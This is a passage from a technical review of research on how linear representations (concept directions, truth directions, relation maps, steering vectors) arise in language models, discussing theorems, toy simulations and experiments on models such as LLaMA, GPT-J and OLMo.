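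The alignment also makes the directions for different concepts perpendicular. If gender is open, settling royalty doesn't change the log odds of "king" against "queen", so the change in the embedding is perpendicular to the difference between the two words' unembeddings. When embeddings and unembeddings align, the unembedding directions for royalty and gender must be perpendicular too. Jiang and colleagues prove this for concepts that are separated in the network. In their data model, however, settling one concept never changes the odds between two surviving tokens that differ only in another, so the argument works for any two concepts. This may be why concepts in their simulations were nearly perpendicular whether or not they depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest another reason, based on the length of the vectors.

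### Simulations and LLaMA-2

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven concepts. The probability of each concept, given those it depended on, was a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. They sampled combinations of values, hid some of the values at random and trained a model to predict the full combination from the rest. Each context and each token had its own freely adjustable vector, with as many entries as there were concepts, so the linear structure could not have come from a network architecture.

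Alignment here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.972 to 0.997 for unembedding differences of the same concept, 0.971 to 0.985 for embedding differences, and 0.973 to 0.990 between embedding and unembedding differences. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent, the averages ranged from 0.91 to 0.996.

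With three concepts, the third theorem requires six mutually perpendicular starting vectors, four for the word pairs and two for the contexts, but a three-dimensional space has room for only three. The vectors in the simulations still aligned, which supports the authors' view that the starting condition is unnecessary. But every run used some form of gradient descent, so the simulations don't show how often another method would find a solution without parallel vectors.

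The set of training contexts also matters. In an illustration with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained only on contexts involving the first two. The difference for the second concept then pointed in different directions depending on whether the first concept was on or off. More varied contexts were needed to separate the concepts, so the conclusion for a single concept does not automatically hold for several.

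However, not every context or combination needs to appear. With ten concepts and a random selection of at most 50 patterns of hidden values, the average cosines were still between 0.946 and 0.974. Leaving out some of the tokens lowered the cosines more. With twelve concepts, the average was 0.896 for unembeddings but only 0.551 for embeddings. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the cause is too little training or the additional zero probabilities that missing tokens create. Missing tokens are the more realistic case, since no real vocabulary has a word for every combination of concepts.

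Two experiments on LLaMA-2 tested for the predicted alignment between embeddings and unembeddings. The first took sentences from books in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and averaged the differences between the embeddings of matching sentences. This average aligned better with the unembedding direction for the same pair of languages than with the directions for unrelated concepts. The second used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "so weak" in one and "so heavy" in the other. The average cosine between the embedding difference and the matching unembedding difference was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for non-matching differences.

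Jiang and colleagues regard this partial alignment as strong support for the theory. The effect has the predicted sign, but a cosine of 0.042 is tiny compared with the 0.98 in the simulations. They point out that natural language is more complex and that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. These explanations are reasonable, but they are also grounds for doubting that the simulated mechanism accounts for most of a real model's geometry.

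The theory also takes its concepts as given, since its data model already contains two-valued concepts that combine freely. In that model, any context that fixes the value of one concept rules out half the vocabulary. If "queen" were very improbable in a male context rather than impossible, its log odds would be finite and the text would eventually determine the differences. The maximum-margin argument would then describe at most the early part of training.

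### What is proved about next-token prediction in general

Real training data also contains exact zeros, but for a different reason: only a small part of the vocabulary ever follows a given context in a finite text. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) works out what gradient descent does in this situation. The analysis covers all tokens and contexts at once and needs no concepts, but it keeps the embeddings fixed and trains only the unembeddings.

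Gradient descent then does two things at the same time. For tokens z and z′ that both follow context x in the training text, the log odds converge to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies:

f(x)·(g(z) − g(z′)) → log [p(z|x)/p(z′|x)].

The scores of tokens that never follow x fall without limit relative to those of tokens that do. The unembeddings keep growing longer, and their overall direction converges to that of a maximum-margin solution. This solution is the set of unembeddings with the smallest sum of squared entries among those that, for each context, give equal scores to all tokens that follow it and scores at least 1 lower to all other tokens.

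The proof assumes that some set of unembeddings can satisfy all these conditions. Thrampoulidis shows that this is possible if the embeddings of all distinct contexts are linearly independent, which requires at least as many entries per vector as there are contexts. Language models have thousands of entries per vector and vastly more contexts, although a nonlinear network could in principle partly compensate. More importantly, the theorem does not imply parallel differences. It identifies one solution among many, and any parallel differences in that solution depend on the embeddings and on which tokens follow which contexts.

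Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, let the embeddings vary too. They add a penalty on the squared length of the vectors and study the best solution as the penalty shrinks to zero, rather than following gradient descent directly. The scores again split into a finite part, which reflects token frequencies, and a growing part, which depends only on which tokens occur. As the growing part comes to dominate, contexts with the same set of next tokens converge to the same direction, even if the tokens' frequencies differ. To test this, they trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. Its embeddings and unembeddings closely resembled the prediction.

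This theory assumes that vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, but most language models use shorter vectors. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues mention word analogies as a possible application but don't derive them. The general results on next-token prediction therefore confirm the principle behind Jiang and colleagues' argument, but not its conclusion.

### Linear structure that fades

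More training doesn't always produce more linear structure. Nearly all long contexts appear only once in the training data, so each has only one observed next token. Similar contexts then have no shared sets of next tokens to bring them together. Existing theory predicts that if all tokens are equally common, a sufficiently flexible model will eventually place the embeddings for different next tokens equally far apart, regardless of meaning.

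Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, examined how models reach that state. In their simplest experiment, each of 800 inputs consisted of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing built into the labels related "red circle" to "red square" or "blue circle". After about 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar embeddings. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened, and the embeddings were closer to the equally spaced arrangement, especially in larger models.

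Colour and shape combine additively in the first stage but not in the second. If the dot product of two embeddings equals the number of attributes they share, each embedding is in effect a colour vector plus a shape vector, so "red circle" minus "blue circle" equals "red square" minus "blue square". Once all eight labels are equally far apart, these two differences are perpendicular. A linear probe can still recover colour from the final arrangement, but it can also recover any other grouping of the eight labels, so its success is weak evidence about how the model organises concepts.

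Jiang and colleagues' data leads to the opposite outcome because many of their contexts allow a whole class of tokens, such as all the female ones, which pulls that class together. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to real language. In 2024 Thrampoulidis considered it essentially improbable that every context would have a single next token, whereas Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis argue that most training on long contexts comes close to this. They also found that the structure can remain visible in earlier layers after it has weakened near the output. A large model may never leave the early stage if its training ends long before it fits every context perfectly.

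### How a direction for truth can arise

The accounts above treat the network that computes the embeddings as a black box or leave it out. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) instead follows one concept, truth, through a small transformer. Several studies have found that linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in a model's internal vectors. Truth is a hard case for theories based on word statistics, because "The capital of France is Rome" contains no word that marks it as false.

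Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model can then use one false statement to predict that others nearby are false. As evidence, they analysed 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect because the labels concern whether an event happened, and a true sentence, such as "The strike did not take place", can describe a "false" event.

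Their toy task uses sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ their attributes, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that infers from the first pair whether the sequence is true can predict the last token better. If there are very many attributes, this reduces the average loss on that token by

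−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The gain is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, about 0.08 bits at 0.99 and about 0.01 bits at 0.999. When ρ is 1, there are no false sequences, so the gain is zero.

#### Why normalisation matters

In the simplest version, a one-layer transformer averages information from all the tokens so far and then divides the resulting vector by its length. This last step, normalisation, is standard in transformers. Ravfogel and colleagues gave every token its own perpendicular directions, so that they could see what the trained layer had learned. "France" contributes a vector for its correct attribute, Paris, and subtracts one for France. "Paris" does the reverse:

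- from "France": (Paris) − (France)
- from "Paris": (France) − (Paris)

If both contributions have equal strength, they cancel. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" gives the sum (Paris) − (France) + (Italy) − (Rome), where nothing cancels, so false pairs produce longer vectors than true ones.

A linear probe can't use this difference before normalisation. Each vector is still the sum of a subject part and an attribute part, so the vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". No linear boundary can therefore separate the first pair from the second.

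Normalisation removes the obstacle. Every vector also contains a fixed component of length 1 that marks the position in the sequence. If all the contributions above have strength 1, the total squared length after averaging is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length turns the fixed component into 1/√2, or 0.71, for every true pair and 1/√3, or 0.58, for every false one. A threshold between the two numbers now separates true from false. (The printed proof leaves the averaging factor out of the squared lengths, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion.)

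The same mechanism improves the prediction of y′. The vector is shorter after a true pair, so normalisation scales up the scores and the model assigns a higher probability to the attribute it has memorised. After a false pair, normalisation scales the scores down. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that three large gradient steps are enough to produce the pattern of cancelling contributions in a simplified model without position markers.

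#### Two phases of training

In the main experiments, the researchers trained every part of the model, including the token vectors and the attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the others. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes, 256-dimensional vectors and a ρ of 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near-certainty even after a false pair. A linear probe for truth began to work only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in false sequences. The probe worked only on normalised vectors, as the theory predicts.

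Raising ρ delayed the second phase, although it still occurred at ρ = 0.999. At ρ = 1, when the training data contained no false statements, the simplified model, which always gives equal attention to all tokens, still developed a truth direction. The fully trained model did not, because it learned to attend to x′ and ignore the first pair, so it had no information about whether that pair was true.

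A natural reading is that the simplified model has to attend to the first pair and learns to cancel it as noise, which happens to separate true pairs from false ones. The truth direction at ρ = 1 is then a by-product of the architecture. When the model can learn where to attend, the direction is useful only if the data include some false sequences. Ravfogel and colleagues show that training on true sequences alone shifts attention towards x′, but they have not yet explained why the direction survives for ρ below 1.

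#### From the toy model to large models

The two phases also appeared when the researchers trained transformers with two, five and nine layers on simple English statements of fact. They paired true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones, so the data still followed their hypothesis by design. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment does not explain how a single direction can separate true from false statements across many subjects.

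In LLaMA-3-8B, an existing pretrained model, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements in one middle layer tended to raise the correct ending's probability again. This is consistent with the model using a truth direction to predict what comes next, but it doesn't show how the direction arose.

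Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B. They measured the quality of a truth probe by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Between steps 3,000 and 80,000, the share of facts that the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 82%, and the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.80. The two phases, learning facts and encoding truth linearly, therefore overlapped. They also found no evidence that normalisation created the truth direction in Pythia, where it formed gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route. For large models, the evidence that training gives an incentive to track truth is stronger than the evidence that models do so through this mechanism.

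### What later layers can read

Another argument is that linear structure is easier for a network to use. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is linear. Decoding a nonlinear representation would take more steps. The final layer is even more constrained, since the softmax formula depends on the embedding only through dot products.

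Linear codes are much more useful if a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that it can hold far more, provided that only a few are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and the layer stores the sum of the active features' directions. A feature is read by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. Every other active feature adds an error in proportion to the overlap between the two directions. If at most k features are active and every overlap is below ε/k, the total error stays below ε.

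Random directions in a high-dimensional space overlap very little, so a layer has room for a great many. For m features, of which k are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough. With ten active features and an error below 0.5, the construction in the proof needs about 22,700 neurons for a million features and about 44,800 for a trillion, so squaring the number of features only about doubles the number of neurons.

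The paper also proves that no linear method can do much better. A linear decoder needs a number of neurons that grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), whereas a nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). The gap widens as more features are active at once.

The result also allows the direction that a feature adds to a vector to be almost perpendicular to the direction used to read that feature, and the directions of different features to be almost the same. Only the overlap between one feature's reading direction and the others' added directions has to be small. So linear coding doesn't predict right angles between unrelated concepts unless something also keeps the vectors short.

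These theorems establish that good linear codes exist but don't show that training finds them. Gradient descent would plausibly favour features that the next layer can already use, because they reduce the loss sooner. Proving this would require analysing how several layers learn together, but Jiang and colleagues treat the vectors as free parameters, and the proof by Ravfogel and colleagues covers a single layer.

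## Where linear structure is found and where it is missing

Within a single language model, one affine map can reproduce most answers about capitals, while every map that researchers have tried for companies and their chief executives fails. These experiments on factual relations contradict the idea that training favours linear codes for everything a model learns, which would make every relation the model knows linear.

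### Relations that one affine map reproduces

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, collected 47 relations covering facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes. Their main model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each relation, they looked for an affine map from the subject's ("Miles Davis") vector in an intermediate layer to the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The relational linearity that Marconato and colleagues define starts from the last layer instead.

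They calculated the map from the model's own derivatives. Let F(s) be the final vector that the model computes from the subject's vector s in a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". Near a particular subject sᵢ,

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where Jᵢ, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of F at sᵢ. Averaging over eight subjects gives a matrix W, the mean of the Jᵢ, and a constant vector b, the mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. If F were exactly affine, all the Jᵢ would be equal and Ws + b would reproduce F(s) for every subject. In practice the map underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant.

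They then applied the map to new subjects, using only facts that GPT-J gets right. A map's faithfulness is the share of these subjects for which it predicts the same first token as the model. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. They also inverted the maps to calculate, for example, what change to the vector for "Miles Davis" should turn the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", and then made that change inside the model. Across relations, the success of these edits had a correlation of 0.84 with faithfulness, which is evidence that the model uses the information the map extracts.

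GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but faithfulness for this relation never exceeded 6% with any layer or linear method the researchers tried. The relations with the largest gaps of this kind had people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

It is hard to prove that no linear map exists. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, so if the vectors of the 69 companies are linearly independent, some affine map sends every company to the right chief executive, and another would fit just as well if the chief executives were shuffled at random. A map is therefore evidence of linear structure only if it also works for companies not used to fit it, and maps estimated from eight companies did not.

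Probes trained on more data can find linear structure that the Jacobian method misses. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues trained probes on thousands of sentences to reproduce a model's own answers about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity or truth. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes matched the model's answers well for all four questions, while the Jacobian method came close only for truth. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two methods needed different prompts and the probes had far more data. Still, the result suggests that a failed Jacobian map is weak evidence that the model represents a property nonlinearly.

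These differences between relations in one model are hard to explain by a cause that applies equally to all concepts, such as a general tendency of gradient descent to find linear solutions. They are easier to explain if linearity depends on something in the text that varies between relations.

### How often the training text mentions a fact

Merullo, Smith and colleagues, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested one candidate, how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together. They took about two dozen factual relations from the same collection and fitted maps for GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo. Because OLMo's developers publish its training data, they could count how often each pair had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They judged the maps mainly by the success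 of edits, because a model early in training often predicts the same token for every subject, which makes faithfulness misleadingly high.

Edit success correlated more strongly with the average number of times a relation's subject-object pairs had appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Average success passed 90% once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations that reached this level early in training already had good maps at early checkpoints.

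A model could answer accurately about a relation but encode it less linearly, as measured by the share of edits that worked, and the reverse also happened. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of edits worked. The stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. For foods and their countries, in one measurement, 65% of edits worked even though the model got only 42% of the answers right.

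None of this shows that frequency causes linearity, because the researchers did not change the training text. Common relations also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, many concern countries, which have distinctive names and appear in many kinds of text. Comparing checkpoints helps a little, because the relation stays the same as its count rises, but everything else about the model improves over the same period. A causal test would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how often the pairs of one relation appear.

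A newer study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with how often pairs appeared together and 0.57 with the frequency of the objects alone. The study counted whole documents, correlated ranks and measured faithfulness rather than edits, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.82, but that figure may overstate how much frequency explains.

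The link between frequency and linear structure favours explanations based on the data, but theories of word statistics require equal ratios between counts, which rare pairs can also have. Frequency may matter because small counts are noisy. If a pair appears together only 21 times, chance can hide a regularity that would be clear after 1,000 occurrences.

### What the subject's vector already contains

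Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor, using a prompt that doesn't mention the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and used the Jacobian to find which tokens the subject's vector makes most likely. Then they checked how high the model's answer to the relation's question ranked among those tokens. For a country, they checked how high its capital ranked, even though the prompt didn't ask for it. This score correlated at 0.74 with faithfulness across the 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

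Here are some of their results for OLMo-3-7B:

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Person and sport played | 63.6 | 95% |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| Landmark and country | 9.2 | 80% |
| Company and headquarters | 4.1 | 54% |
| Star and constellation | 11.7 | 47% |
| Country and currency | 1.3 | 40% |
| Person and father | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company and chief executive | 1.0 | 5% |

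The number of possible answers, which Hernandez and colleagues suspected was the cause, can't be the whole explanation. Each country has its own capital, just as each company has its own chief executive, but there are far fewer countries than companies, and people mention capitals far more often than chief executives. The figure for capitals is also rough, because it comes from fewer than ten test countries.

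Rohweder and colleagues then tested what each part of the maps does. Of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12. It still gave 12 when they kept its constant b but replaced its matrix W with the one for largest cities. With the constant alone, it gave none. The constant therefore seems to select the kind of answer, while the matrix carries over information already in the subject's vector. A matrix from the neutral prompt gave only seven capitals, so what the matrix carries over depends partly on the question.

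This result favours an explanation based on how the earlier layers build a subject's vector. If they add information about the capital to the vector for "France" but none about the chief executive to the vector for a company, a later map can recover only the capital. The theories of emergence discussed so far barely cover this process.

Some of the measured differences come from scoring only the first token of an answer. In the relation between people and their universities, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, which a map can reproduce without any information about where they studied. Two relations with years as answers at first scored 100% because the first token of each answer was a space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 74% and 79%.

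### Days and months on a circle

Other exceptions are concepts that need more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such concepts by grouping the features that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found that both models place the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles.

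Engels and colleagues count a circle as a genuinely two-dimensional feature if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent features or two that are never active at the same time. Four equally common, evenly spaced points on a circle fail this test because they can be rotated to form the corners of an upright square, with one independent yes-or-no feature on each axis. Seven points on a circle can't form a grid like this, because the number of points in a grid is its rows times its columns, and 7 is prime. Real vectors scatter around these positions, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came to splitting. The days of the week ranked ninth hardest to split out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features.

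The researchers also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can often answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the point for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circles too but gets only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

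Whether this is a counterexample depends on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues call the circle linear because it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension. Two linear probes, one for each coordinate of the plane, can recover a day's position. Moving one day later is a rotation by about 51 degrees, which is a linear map, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's arithmetic on digits. The circle therefore contradicts the claim that every concept has a single direction, but the relation between neighbouring days can still be linear.

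The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most about 6 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same length in a different direction, computed from early and late times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

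When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. This fits the account based on word statistics quite well, since that account explains where the seven words should lie relative to each other but gives no reason for the positions between them to mean anything.

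### Codes that depend on magnitude

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a fixed-length vector forward as memory, can depart more clearly from linearity. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks could store the tokens at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. The researchers compare these codes to an onion because they form nested layers.

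The digits of a decimal number give a rough analogy. One can store the sequence 3, 7, 2 as 3.72, read off the 3, subtract it, multiply by ten and read off the 7. This procedure recovers every digit, but no weighted sum gives the second digit, because adding 1 to 3.72 leaves that digit unchanged while adding 0.1 changes it. Similarly, any single direction in the network's memory mixes several layers of the onion.

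The smallest networks, with memories of 48 or 64 entries, learned only the onion mechanism. Those with 128 or more entries learned to store the token at each position in its own linear subspace, although their codes were also compatible with the onion mechanism. This difference supports explanations based on capacity, as does Zhou and Klindt's result for vectors with too few entries.

The onion representation is consistent with the identifiability theorems. While the network outputs the first token, the tokens it is storing for later don't affect its prediction. Equivalent models can store such information differently, one linearly and another in onion-like layers.

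### Whose disc is it?

A code can also look nonlinear because researchers have defined the feature in an inconvenient way. Researchers trained a small language model on records of moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, and then tried to read the position of the discs from its vectors. According to Lee and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones. Probes that distinguished the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours") were 99% accurate in a middle layer.

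The two descriptions contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1:

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (m = 1) | black | white |
| Yours (m = −1) | white | black |

On a plot of m against t, black discs are at two opposite corners of a square and white discs are at the other two. No straight line separates the two colours, so a model that represents both m and t linearly can still fail a linear test for colour.

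This example favours the view that models recover latent concepts, though the concepts may not be the ones people think of first. The model has to predict legal moves, and the rules are the same for both players once discs count as "mine" and "yours". The example also shows that the claim is hard to refute, because after any failed probe someone can suggest that a different definition of the feature would have worked. Predicting the right definition from the task before fitting the probe would be a much stronger test.

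### Why the middle layers are different

All the theorems based on the softmax formula concern the last layer, but Lee and colleagues find that probes and steering often work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, linear methods for detecting and changing traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. In Llama 3.1 8B, Valer and colleagues could detect language and tense with probes in the early layers, while subjectivity and truth were clearest in the middle. Lee and colleagues consider the reason for the mismatch between the theorems and the best-performing layers an open problem.

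An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues suggests a partial answer. For the sport that an athlete plays, their map worked when it took its input from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but failed abruptly at later layers. When the prompts listed each athlete and sport with no words in between, as in "LeBron James basketball", the map kept improving at the later layers. In the ordinary prompt, the token after the athlete's name is "plays", and knowing the sport does little to help predict it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the last layers erase such information in favor of information about the next token.

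The mathematical results are strongest for the last layer, but a subject's vector may contain the least information about the subject there. The middle layers still have to supply information to later layers, which fits the argument that networks tend to learn linear codes because the next layer can easily extract information from them.

Identifiability is harder to establish in a model's middle layers because the rest of the network is nonlinear. After the last layer, only dot products remain, and the proof by Roeder and colleagues relies on this. In a middle layer, one could replace every entry of the vectors by its cube, as long as the later layers began by taking cube roots. The predictions would stay the same, but differences between vectors that were parallel before would generally no longer be parallel. A real layer can compute such a correction only approximately, so a theorem about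 middle layers would need assumptions about which changes the later layers can undo.

### Whether behaviour determines a steering vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector in a middle layer. Let J be the Jacobian that describes how the scores of all tokens respond to small changes in that layer. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the scores to first order. They also argue that one can multiply the layer's vectors by an invertible matrix A, which turns v into Av, and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate.

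The second argument compares two models with different weights, so it does not show that v is ambiguous within a single model. The first works only if some nonzero v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, and the size of J does not guarantee this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 4,000 entries, J has many more rows than columns, so there may be no such v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite other studies to argue that many directions have little effect in practice. But J also changes with the prompt, so v and v + v₀ would be equivalent in general only if v₀ had no effect in any prompt.

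If two steering vectors v and v′ in the last layer have the same effect on the log odds of every pair of tokens, then (v − v′)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = 0 for every pair. Under the diversity condition, v and v′ must then be equal. Behaviour therefore determines the steering vector in the last layer of a given model that meets this condition, and can fail to do so only in earlier layers or in models that violate it.

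To test their claim, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the generated text mainly by counting characteristic words. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made almost no difference to the scores. However, the random vectors on their own also achieved 95% to 100% of the original effect, whereas the theory predicts that a vector with Jv₀ = 0 should have no effect by itself. A more likely explanation is that the scores barely respond to steering, in which case the experiment can't show whether two steering vectors are equivalent.

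Gupta and colleagues' train-time experiment had a better control. A random change of the same length moved the predicted hour by less than 0.03 hours, so the shift of one to two hours must have come from the direction they chose.

### Geometry that random vectors reproduce

Some of the reported right angles could also be due to chance. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. With 2,048 dimensions this is 0.022, so most random pairs are within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. Golechha and Nandi found in 2024 that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too. Lee and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Park and colleagues that concepts which can vary independently are perpendicular.

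The same objection applies to the nearly perpendicular steps from general to specific concepts in hierarchies. Suppose that whitening has made the vectors of three unrelated words perpendicular and equally long:

- "teapot": (1, 0, 0)
- "Tuesday": (0, 1, 0)
- "gravel": (0, 0, 1)

If we call the three words a category and represent it by their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the step from the category to "teapot" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Its dot product with the category is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two vectors are exactly perpendicular even though the hierarchy is meaningless. Real vocabularies have more words than dimensions, so whitening can make the words only approximately perpendicular, but critics still obtained similar right angles from nonsense categories and from random, untrained unembeddings.

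Right angles in a large model are therefore weak evidence for any account of emergence. They are more informative in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, where the main experiments used vectors with only three to seven entries. Random vectors with so few entries are often far from perpendicular, so those right angles support the account based on training. In a large model, parallel differences are more convincing than right angles, because random differences in a large space are almost never parallel.

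The right baseline depends on the claim. For the geometry of categories, researchers can shuffle the labels, as Nava and Wyart did, or repeat the analysis on an untrained model. For probes, they can pair each answer with the vector of a different text. Valer and colleagues avoided a false positive this way. Their probe for subjectivity in Gemma 2 2B had a low error, but so did one trained on mismatched vectors, because the model gave nearly the same answer for every sentence.

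## How often the two questions are confused

The theorems of Roeder and colleagues and of Marconato and colleagues are easy to overstate. Readers can mistake linear identifiability, which is a relation between two models, for linear representation, which is a property of a single model. Marconato and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that produce the same distribution, and readers can misremember this as showing that it holds in all of them. Readers can also forget that a theorem deriving linear structure from a description of the text applies only if that description is accurate. Any of these mistakes makes it look as if someone has already explained why language models have linear structure.

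### Two models or one

Linear identifiability doesn't imply linear representation. Suppose the vectors of two Othello models are invertible linear images of each other, and no linear probe can read the colour of a disc from the first model's vectors. Then no linear probe can read it from the second model's vectors either, because the linear map between them would convert any probe that worked on the second model into one that worked on the first.

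The implication also fails in the other direction, because two models can both represent their features linearly without a linear map between their vectors. Suppose that texts have three independent features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, but each model's vectors have only two entries. One model stores (z₁, z₂) and the other stores (z₁, z₃), so both represent their features linearly. But two texts that differ only in z₃ have the same vector in the first model and different vectors in the second, so no map, linear or otherwise, can turn the first model's vectors into the second's.

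*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) takes this step from one model to two. It proposes that models trained on the same data share a set of universal features, that each model's vectors combine these features linearly, and that a linear map may therefore connect a small model to a large one. As the example shows, such a map works only if the small model keeps the features that the large one uses. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis, so it does not misread a theorem.

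Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) make a clearer slip in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They assume that a language model's embedding is a linear function of the concepts behind the text. To support this, they write that "theoretical work justifies why linear properties could arise in these models", and cite Jiang and colleagues, Roeder and colleagues, and Marconato and colleagues together. Jiang and colleagues do try to explain why linear properties arise, but Roeder and colleagues compare two models, and their theorem would hold even if neither had any linear structure that people would recognise.

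The proofs don't depend on the sentence, which only motivates the assumption. Joshi and colleagues want to find steering vectors without labelled examples, so they use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, such as descriptions of two frames with different colours and textures but the same shape. They assume that if the concepts change by δ, the embedding changes by Aδ for some fixed matrix A. Under further conditions, an autoencoder that perfectly reconstructs these embedding changes recovers δ up to an invertible matrix.

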